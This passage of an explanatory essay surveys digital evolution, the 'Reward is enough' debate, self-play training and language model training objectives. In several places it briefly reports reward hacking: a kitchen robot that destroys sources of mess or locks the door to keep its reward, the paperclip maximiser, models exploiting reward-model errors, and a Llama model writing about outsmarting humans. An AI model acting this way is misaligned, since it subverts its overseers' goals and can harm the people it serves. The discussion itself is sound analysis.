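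The researchers start with one warrior and evolve a second to defeat it, then evolve a third against the first two, and so on. This is a form of self-play, since the opponents are earlier products of the same training. Within each round, the language model rewrites existing warriors, and the system keeps the best warrior of each type. A warrior's type is defined by how many processes it starts and how much memory it covers. Keeping the best of each type preserves unusual designs that may lead to better ones later.

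One round of the method produced specialists. Together, the warriors from separate one-round runs defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but a single warrior beat only about 28 percent of them. Over many rounds, the champions performed better against human-written warriors they had not encountered before. Champions from separate runs also behaved increasingly alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

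The warriors fight to survive, but survival does not lead to reproduction in the way it does in Tierra. Kumar and colleagues' system scores each battle, selects which warriors to keep and prompts the language model for new versions. People therefore chose survival as the objective and could have chosen another. The warriors do become more general, but only against more opponents in the same game.

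### How much the small worlds explain

The five systems differ in what they selected and in what they had to begin with:

| System | What selection favoured | Starting point | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Fast copying and avoiding removal | A program that could only copy itself | Shorter programs, parasites and defences |
| Avida | Fast copying, with extra processor time for logic | A program that could only copy itself | Logic functions, including EQU |
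| PolyWorld | Survival and reproduction in a landscape | Agents with simple neural networks | More complex neural activity, up to a plateau |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on human coding tests | A coding agent with a trained language model | Better tools and working methods |
| Digital Red Queen | Outlasting earlier champions | A warrior and a trained language model | Warriors that beat a wider range of opponents |

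Systems with a designer's test produced the skills most useful to people because people chose tests that rewarded those skills. Survival pressure can produce more than parasites and plateaus. It produced crows and octopuses, in a world with far more to find, avoid and remember than 60,000 cells of computer memory. The digital populations were also tiny, with 3,600 members each in Avida.

Designers' tests have the same kind of limit. A program in Avida that performs all nine logic functions can earn no further reward for logic, just as an efficient copier in Tierra has little left to improve. Neither kind of selection can favour an ability that does not affect how well a program reproduces.

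Restrictions on the size of its neural networks may have limited PolyWorld more directly. *Energy costs and neural complexity evolution in changing environments* (2025) notes that earlier studies, including Yaeger and Sporns's, imposed such restrictions. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon tested their effect in Geb, another simulated world with approximately natural selection. He varied the maximum number of neurons per individual and the size of the world, which limits the population. He concluded that the complexity of the most complex individual can keep rising as these limits rise, which supports the view that small worlds cause at least some of the plateaus. But a more complex individual, with a larger network in a larger world, is not necessarily able to reach more goals.

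Rivals can make a small world more demanding, because each improvement in one program gives the others a new problem. This happened with the parasites in Tierra, and *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports a similar effect in Avida, where a parasite infects a host by performing the same logic function that the host uses to take in resources. The parasite then takes some of the host's processor time. In Digital Red Queen, however, each new champion changes the challenge less than the previous one did, because it joins a longer list of opponents.

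World size can't be the whole explanation, because Avida's populations had the same memory and instructions whether or not EQU evolved. They differed in whether simpler functions were rewarded. A larger world probably helps mainly if it contains problems at many levels of difficulty, so that a slightly better program gains a slight advantage. To separate the effect of the world from that of the type of selection, researchers would have to put two groups of identical simple organisms in a large, varied world, letting one compete only to reproduce and rewarding the other for solving problems. None of the five systems provides that comparison, and the two most recent start with language models that had already learned from human writing.

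## The kitchen robot and intelligence from an arbitrary reward

Nobody has run that experiment, but four researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind have in effect predicted its result. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued that an agent in a rich enough world needs intelligence to do well at almost any goal. They work in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward, a number it receives after acting. On their view, organisms that competed to reproduce and organisms that earned rewards for solving problems could both become intelligent.

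The first example is a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To avoid hunger, it has to recognise good nuts, pick them up, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs some social skill, because other squirrels steal nuts and it may have to bluff about where it hides its own. All these abilities help the squirrel keep its stomach full, although none of them is part of the reward.

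The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through occasional inspections by a person. The robot must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, even when they are half hidden or caked with food. It also has to know what utensils are, handle them and remember where they are. If it understands conversation, it can predict mess, for example when it hears people discuss a dinner party. It will also have less to clean if it can persuade young children to make less mess. The robot's goal is to provide a service, and its own survival is not part of that goal.

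### How rewards add up

The robot's task is to maximise its cumulative reward, not the reward of the moment. One common version is the discounted sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose the robot receives 1 for each hour in which the kitchen is clean and 0 otherwise. If it mops at once, the children make a new mess every second hour, so its rewards over four hours are 1, 0, 1, 0. If it spends the first hour teaching them to eat at the table, its rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1. With γ = 0.9,

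mopping: 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 = 1.81

teaching: 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.44

Teaching earns more total reward, so the best robot needs foresight and some understanding of children. But with γ = 0.3, mopping earns 1.09 and teaching about 0.42, so a robot with neither ability does better.

### Why pebbles might be enough

Silver and colleagues claim that many abilities will arise as means to a single simple goal, and that many different goals would have this effect. This is a stronger claim than saying that a designer can in principle train any behaviour by rewarding it directly. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would still have to see, move and handle food. A robot that maximised healthy eating would need many of the same skills as one that cleans.

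Their most extreme example is an agent that receives a reward of 1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may need to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move stones. It could collect more by persuading people to help, using vehicles, quarrying and shaping new pebbles, or building a corporation that collects them.

Silver and colleagues treat evolution as a special case, in which reproductive success is the reward that happened to drive the emergence of natural intelligence. Designers can choose other rewards and maximise them by methods other than mutation, and the result may be a very different kind of intelligence.

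They claim that a rich environment makes intelligence necessary and that the content of the goal matters much less. But they say only that intelligence "may be quite robust" to the choice of reward, and some rewards require no intelligence, such as a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does. The agent also doesn't need the vast range of environments in Legg and Hutter's measure. One environment as varied as the natural world could be enough, because an animal that lives in it must forage, fight and flee.

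### What would count as evidence

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that behaviour can fit this hypothesis without supporting it. He borrows Gould and Lewontin's example of someone who explained Aztec human sacrifice as a solution to a shortage of meat. The Aztecs did sometimes eat the victims, but only privileged people, who already had enough food, ate them. Finding a reward that a behaviour might serve proves little, because we can nearly always think of one.

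Roitblat also calls the argument circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. This objection goes too far. Even if a successful pebble collector is by definition good at collecting pebbles, the definition doesn't imply that collecting them takes memory, language and persuasion. A rich world in which a very simple agent did as well as any other would be evidence against that claim.

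Insects seem to show that a rich environment need not produce much intelligence, since they share forests with squirrels and reproduce in enormous numbers with tiny brains. Silver and colleagues could answer that a beetle and a squirrel in the same tree face different environments, because they define the agent as the decision-making part alone and treat its body as part of the environment. They also allow that the agent's capacity is limited. This answer is consistent, but it makes their claim hard to test, because anyone can say afterwards that an environment that didn't produce intelligence wasn't rich enough for that agent.

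Roitblat is largely right about the evidence. The squirrel, the robot and the pebble collector are illustrations. Silver and colleagues cite experiments in board games, video games and robotic gripping, which they acknowledge are far narrower than the world animals face.

### Shortcuts and conflicting goals

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) criticises the kitchen robot example. A robot that maximised cleanliness might destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, people have to tell the robot in advance what it must not do, since it can't reasonably learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. People also have to show it what a spotless glass looks like, so some of the intelligence comes from them.

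Silver and colleagues could reply that a person inspects the kitchen and would presumably give a low score to a robot that had harmed someone. They could also say that the destructive robot might be highly intelligent, and so a failure of control rather than a counterexample. But an empty kitchen stays clean without much perception, memory or tact. If a robot can lock the door and keep collecting its reward, a rich world outside no longer makes intelligence necessary. The content of the goal therefore matters more than the pebble example suggests, because a goal requires intelligence only if it is hard to satisfy by simple means.

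Glukhov adds that real goals conflict, an objection that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, develop in detail. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a single reward could be a weighted sum of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a robot has three possible routines:

| Routine | Cleanliness | Safety |
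|---|---|---|
| Scrub constantly with harsh chemicals | 10 | 0 |
| Touch nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Clean carefully | 4 | 4 |

A family might well prefer careful cleaning. If cleanliness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, careful cleaning totals 4 and the other two routines total 10w and 10(1 − w). One of those two is always at least 5, so careful cleaning never has the highest total. The weighted sum causes this problem, and a different single-number reward can avoid it. If the robot's only reward is the lower of its two scores at the end of the day, careful cleaning earns 4 and the other routines earn nothing.

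The best reply to Vamplew and colleagues comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The reward hypothesis is Sutton's older idea that maximising cumulative reward can express anything we mean by a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories. They prove that a reward based only on the latest experience can express the goal exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

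- Completeness: the goal ranks any two prospects or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: for any best, middle and worst prospect, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
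- Consistency over time: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which works like γ.

An absolute priority breaks the continuity condition. Suppose a family would never accept any risk to a child in return for a cleaner kitchen. For them, a gamble between a spotless kitchen and an injured child can never be exactly as good as a safe kitchen with a few crumbs, because even the smallest chance of injury makes the gamble worse. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2024) points out that a single reward also excludes goals with values that people can't compare. Justice and mercy may be such values.

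These results limit which goals designers can express, which matters a great deal for a service robot. They matter less for the origin of intelligence, because Silver and colleagues need only some simple rewards that call for many abilities. Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the reward hypothesis with their own, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one goal. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a single reward is enough for learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. They note that evolution, with reproduction as its single objective, produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, likewise argue that one minimal test, surviving long enough to reproduce, can yield animals that fly, see and hear, as long as new variants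 keep appearing.

Vamplew and colleagues still think it more practical to give an agent several rewards from the start. If a family has a baby and wants safety to count for more, a robot that has learned from separate rewards for cleanliness and safety can adjust almost at once, while one that has seen only their sum has much more to relearn.

### From the best agent to one that learns

If the best possible pebble collector were as clever as a person, we would know what success requires, but not how such an agent could come about. In Avida, for example, 50 populations could earn a reward only for performing EQU. The fittest possible programs would have performed it, but EQU did not evolve in any of those populations.

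Silver and colleagues distinguish these two ideas. Their main hypothesis concerns agents that are good at maximising reward by any method, including undiscovered ones. They address where intelligence comes from only in a separate conjecture, that powerful learning agents in complex environments will in practice become intelligent. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

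An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may pick one up by accident while moving at random, and learn to do it again. But it won't found a corporation by accident, and a partly built corporation may not bring in any more pebbles. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself. Once it has learned that it usually finds pebbles after reaching a beach, it can treat reaching the beach as progress, and also finding the road that leads there. The agent can also learn to predict its surroundings and plan with those predictions, or watch what others do. These methods help when rewards are long delayed, but only experiments can show whether they help enough.

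Roitblat argues that reward can only select among actions an agent already produces. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. In evolution, new variants come from mutation and recombination, while in AI, designers supply much of what the agent starts with. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but its designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board and a method for searching through moves. A reader commented on the article that survival and reproduction also shaped what animals inherit. Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge must be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has time to learn. A robot, however, would get such knowledge from its designers.

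Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gives a different reason for doubt in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). A young bird must learn to sing well, so the part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better. But a bird that sings badly needs more practice, so the part that controls how it spends its time should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. One signal can't do both jobs, and rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would lose interest just when it should keep practising. Byrnes reports that birds evolved different reward signals for the two parts.

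Perception has a similar problem. A camper might wake to see a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain changed to make such bad experiences less likely, he might learn to avoid camping, but he might also learn not to recognise spiders. According to Byrnes, low-level perception avoids this by learning to predict sensory input instead of learning from the main reward.

Byrnes concludes that the hypothesis is mostly false for learning within a single lifetime and trivial if evolution counts as the learner. He expects Silver and colleagues to reply that an agent with several internal signals is still a reinforcement learner, and their article does allow for such signals. On that reading, one reward is enough to define success, but the agent may need other signals to learn.

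The evolutionary version is less trivial than Byrnes suggests. The existence of humans shows that selection for reproduction can produce intelligence, but it doesn't show that selection for collecting pebbles would. Even a bacterium can reproduce, so natural selection had differences in reproduction to act on from very early in the history of life. Bacteria don't collect round pebbles, so a designer who replaced reproduction with pebble collecting would have to start with agents that could already find a few.

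### Rewards measured in people's lives

By learning from human writing, language models had by 2025 become far more general than any game-playing agent. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that earlier agents trained by reward had not progressed from simulations to open-ended problems. But they argue that imitating people has limits, and that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience.

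Silver and Sutton repeat the 2021 hypothesis but add that pursuing one fixed reward does not seem to suit an AI system that people want to steer towards many different goals. They also want rewards to depend on results. If an expert scores a cake recipe before anyone has baked it, the reward reflects only the expert's opinion, and the agent can't discover recipes that experts undervalue. If someone eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, Silver and Sutton call the reward "grounded".

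Users would choose the goal. Someone might ask an agent to improve their fitness, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If they wanted help with Spanish, the reward could be their exam results. The agent would learn to increase the reward, and the network would learn from the user's feedback how to adjust it. If the user became exhausted, the network could give more weight to sleep and less to steps. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, because the balance between goals can change, though the agent still receives a single number.

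Vamplew and colleagues had also compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Silver and Sutton reply that the reward could change in response to signs of human concern, long before the resources ran out. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their reply also depends on people noticing the problem in time and still being able to change the reward.

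In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) proposes active inference, in which an agent acts to reduce surprise, so that people would not have to keep designing rewards. Silver and colleagues had argued in 2021 that minimising surprise does not give an agent a way to pursue whatever goals people choose.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. According to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), the company is worth $5 billion and plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* quotes Silver comparing the law of intelligence he hopes to find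 with Darwin's explanation of life.

How well such agents learn will depend partly on how often they receive a result. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. An agent that teaches Spanish might have to wait for an exam that its student takes once a term. Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of real-world results could limit how fast AI improves itself, but it would also slow down an agent learning to teach.

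## Competition without survival in agents trained by self-play

In self-play, an agent plays games against itself. It gets feedback far more often than an agent that teaches Spanish, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Self-play also separates competition from survival, which people often confuse. In nature, an animal that keeps losing contests may starve or fail to breed, and Tierra removed losing programs from memory. In self-play, people decide what counts as winning, and the loser stays in training, where its parameters change to make it less likely to lose the same way again.

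### The training loop

Liu and his co-workers used self-play to teach language models simple games (Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*). *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on their method, divides the training loop into four steps:

1. The computer picks a game.
2. Two copies of the same network play it against each other.
3. A program that knows the rules gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or gives both 0 for a draw.
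4. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely.

The updated network then plays both sides of the next game. Since the winner and the loser are the same network, neither can outlive the other or leave more copies.

An opponent that improves at the same rate keeps the games useful. Liu and colleagues track the average reward, b, that the network has recently earned in each game and in each role, such as first or second player. The network learns from the difference between its latest reward, R, and that average:

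A = R − b

If the network always loses to a much stronger opponent, R is −1, b falls to −1 and A is 0, so the network learns nothing. The same happens if it always wins, because R and b are then both 1. Against an equal opponent, b is about 0 and every win or loss gives a strong signal. A copy of the network is always roughly its equal, so the opponent improves as the network does.

When Liu and colleagues removed these averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

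Some projects combine self-play with something closer to natural selection, though the systems described here did not need it. In population-based training, many agents train at once, and altered copies of the strongest replace the weakest.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. It started with random moves. At each turn, its network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search procedure used these estimates to look ahead. After each game, training brought the estimates closer to the search's choices and the game's result, which improved later searches.

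AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports about 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero was general in the sense that one design could learn three board games, with separate training for each.

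AlphaZero protects its king only because losing the king loses the game. If the first player to lose a king won instead, the same training would presumably produce a program that gave its king away. Protecting the king is an instrumental goal that comes from the rules people chose.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, moved self-play from board games to a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and as many seekers move around an area with walls, boxes and ramps, and can grab objects or lock them in place. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward. After that, each hider gets 1 at every step if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. No agent earns a reward for touching a box or ramp.

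Six strategies appeared in turn:

| New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders lock boxes together to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps far away from the shelter | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | About 380 million |
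| Hiders first lock all the unused boxes too | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked away the ramps. Surfing was possible because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when off the ground. In another version, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and boxed them in.

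Hiders in the hide-and-seek game do not die, although a hider in its shelter looks like a prey animal. One network controls both teams, so it learns to hide and to seek at the same time.

With the standard settings, the agents needed 34 hours of training and 31.7 billion frames of simulated play to learn to defend against ramps. Only two strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues made the world less varied by removing the walls, fixing the starting positions and always using one hider, one seeker and seven boxes. This fits the view in *Reward is enough* that a rich environment matters, although even the full version of hide-and-seek produced no new strategies after the sixth.

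Baker and colleagues compared this competition with a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents moved boxes a lot when only new box positions earned the reward, but much less when anything new they observed counted, presumably because they could find novelty almost anywhere. In the competition, rivals gave agents a reason to use the boxes without anyone having to specify that boxes were important.

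The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned anything more general from hide-and-seek. They gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared their performance with that of agents trained from scratch and agents trained on curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly.

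The shelter result is the most informative because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Agents from the first stage, before any had used a box or ramp, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Memory improved more clearly. Agents from the last stage did 20 percent better than those from the first at returning to where they had started. Baker and colleagues suspect that the building skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be reused easily.

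### From poker to maths

Liu and colleagues found much better transfer in 2025, but with language models that had already learned from human writing. They trained the models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a negotiation game in which players trade resources, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards. They then gave the models eight tests of maths, science and general reasoning, none of which involved games. Self-play on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent.

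They also trained this model in several other ways:

| Training | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's winning poker games | 37.4 |
| Kuhn poker by self-play | 43.4 |
| All three games by self-play | 44.5 |
| Maths problems with known answers | 46.0 |

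The model's win rate against the fixed Gemini model rose from 0 to 62.5 percent. In self-play, the model won 50 to 52 percent of games against a slightly earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against Gemini had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses, whereas the self-play model kept facing new problems. The test scores are better evidence for this than the win rates, because a model that was learning poker properly would also start to beat Gemini. Gemini also still won more than a third of the games, so it wasn't too easy an opponent. The early games against Gemini were probably a bigger problem, since a model that never wins learns almost nothing. In self-play, the model can also learn from both players' moves, which may explain part of the advantage.

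Playing poker could help a model with maths by training it to work through cases. A player with the lowest card who faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so folding is better. In late training, this kind of case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 percent of the poker games and 71 percent of the maths solutions that Liu and colleagues analysed. Explicit calculation of expected winnings appeared in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the maths solutions. Another language model classified the reasoning. Finding the same pattern in both places doesn't prove that the trained model learned it from poker.

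The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained about as much as the smaller version, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, rose only from 23.9 to 25.9. A model already trained to reason rose from 60.4 to 61.8. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from getting a base model to use abilities it already had. Self-play still added about two points to a model already trained on maths problems.

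*Vision-Zero* (2025) found a smaller benefit from training on games for models that also process images. In its game, players give clues to identify a spy among them. Training on the version with the fewest players raised the average score on six tests by 1.3 percent, and versions with more players raised it further.

### Setting problems without a rival

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model without an opponent. The model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them. It writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The model must then work out one missing part: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself from some examples. The computer checks the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. The process started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

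The model earns a reward of 1 for each correct solution. To reward it for setting a good problem, the system has it attempt the problem several times and measures the share of correct attempts, s:

reward for the problem = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward for the problem = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model therefore earns 0.75 for a problem it solves in two of eight attempts, 0.25 for one it solves in six of eight, and nothing for one it always or never solves.

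On standard tests of coding and maths, the overall score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training problem was about code. The overall score was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected, but several models trained specifically on maths did better in maths. Larger models gained more. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter one gained 13.2, though Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2.

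*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used the same code to test whether the models had learned to solve new problems or become more reliable at ones they could already solve. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 percent of its attempts and another in 5 percent. After training, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt score rises from 17.5 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

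Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The trained models did better than the original models when both had only a few attempts. With many attempts, the original models did better, though that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that self-play remains limited by what the original model could already do. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

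### Does rivalry matter?

Absolute Zero shows that a language model can improve without an opponent to beat. The model's problem-setting role is a little like a rival's, because it gets more reward when the solver fails more often. But it gets no reward for a problem the solver can't solve at all, while a true rival would gain most from an opponent who always loses.

The improvement of about ten points is similar to that from poker and the other games, but the two experiments used different models and tests, so we can't tell from them which method is better. A fair comparison would train the same model for the same amount of time, once against copies of itself and once on problems it had set for itself.

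For now, a supply of suitable problems seems more important than rivalry. Training against fixed opponents didn't help, and training on ordinary maths problems produced a higher average score than training on the games. Most of the eight tests were in maths, which favoured the maths training, but the result still shows that a model can improve as much without a rival.

Experiments differ on how much the problem setter itself needs training. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding their model for setting good problems, its overall score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. In *V-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, freezing the question setter removed nearly all the benefit in maths. The model scored 45.4 percent, compared with 46.9 for the full method and 45.2 before training. These results may be compatible. In the version tested by Zhao and colleagues, the latest model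 still set the problems, so its problem setting may also have improved as it got better at solving them, whereas V-Zero's frozen question setter couldn't improve.

The exact difficulty of the problems seems to matter less. Chae and colleagues found that the problems in Absolute Zero grew harder during training, but that rewarding the model for problems it could solve half the time slightly lowered its accuracy.

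Problems also have to be sound and varied. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) used coding tasks like those in Absolute Zero and found that removing the filter on training problems made performance collapse irreversibly, whatever the reward. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes some collapses to problems that look different but exercise the same few skills. With better checks, the method can work well. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) reports that software agents trained on tasks they set themselves performed nearly as well as agents trained on human-written tasks.

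Competition may still be useful when nobody knows which problems to set. The hiders and seekers discovered uses for ramps that their designers had not thought of, which the curious agents mostly did not. Each successful move gave the other side a new problem without anyone having to choose it, as happened with the parasites in Tierra.

### What people supplied

All these systems depend on rules that people wrote. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces human-written problems with human-designed games. In Absolute Zero, people chose the programming language and the three kinds of problem. They also wrote the checks, which block programs that use certain risky functions and run each program twice to make sure the output is the same.

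Self-play therefore shows that competition can produce complex skills without differences in survival or reproduction, but not yet that broad intelligence can arise this way from scratch. AlphaZero started without human examples and learned only board games. The language models can do much more, but they first learned from human writing.

That writing may also have introduced competitive ideas. After Absolute Zero training, a Llama model produced a passage about wanting "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend human oversight. The training had no rival to outsmart, so the idea may have come from text the model had already learned. However, one passage is weak evidence of a lasting motive.

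*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trains a very small network, with a million parameters, on programs instead of human writing. The programs come from a generator that is rewarded for producing useful training material. When tested on predicting ordinary text, the network scored 5.34, compared with 7.75 for a network trained on random programs (lower is better). Self-play can therefore teach a network something relevant to human language before it has learned from any, but predicting text better is still far from being able to hold a conversation.

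## Language models trained to predict text and to be useful

Large language models can do far more than AlphaZero. They write software, prove theorems, play unfamiliar games and answer questions on almost any subject. Training adjusts a single network that has no offspring, so the system itself faces no survival pressure. This makes language models the strongest existing case of broad ability without such pressure.

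Developers usually train these models in stages with three objectives. A model first learns to predict text. It then learns to give answers that people prefer, and to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. The order of the last two varies, and developers often mix them.

### Predicting the next word

A computer first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens,

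loss = −(1/T) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂) + … + log P(y_T)]

Here P(y₁) is the probability that the network gave to the first token, P(y₂) the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. Suppose a text continues with the words "the kettle boiled", and the network gives these three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms,

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77

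If training raises the probability of "kettle" from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.54.

This formula has no term for reasoning, but many abilities reduce the loss. A network first reduces it by learning grammar and common phrases. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", it can memorise the answer, but it can't memorise every product that might appear, so at some point it does better by calculating. Keeping track of the pieces helps it predict the next move in the record of a chess game. *Reward is enough* makes the same argument about an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles.

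Predicting text also has an advantage over collecting pebbles, because human writing contains problems at every level of difficulty and partial progress reduces the loss. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Avida's populations evolved EQU only when simpler functions were also rewarded, and a network that learns from text gets something like those intermediate rewards at every token.

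The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. A person reading 250 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to read them all. Researchers call the result of this stage a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

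### Giving answers that people prefer

In the next stage, people typically compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, s, that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of judges would choose A. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers with high scores. This objective is the closest of the three to a pure service goal.

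*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model this way. The researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, scored each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear difference. They trained a second reward model on 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

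The researchers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. Using them for longer risked teaching the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which would raise its score without improving its answers.

### Getting checkable answers right

Mathematics and programming offer a more reliable reward. A computer can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run a program and see whether it passes a set of tests. Guo and colleagues have the model attempt each question 16 times and compare each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

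A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. As in self-play, the model learns nothing from a question it always or never gets right.

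For a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers gave the base model no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage. They asked it to write out its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers and the required format. Their main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers.

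The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Nobody rewarded these habits directly. They spread because solutions with them were more often correct.

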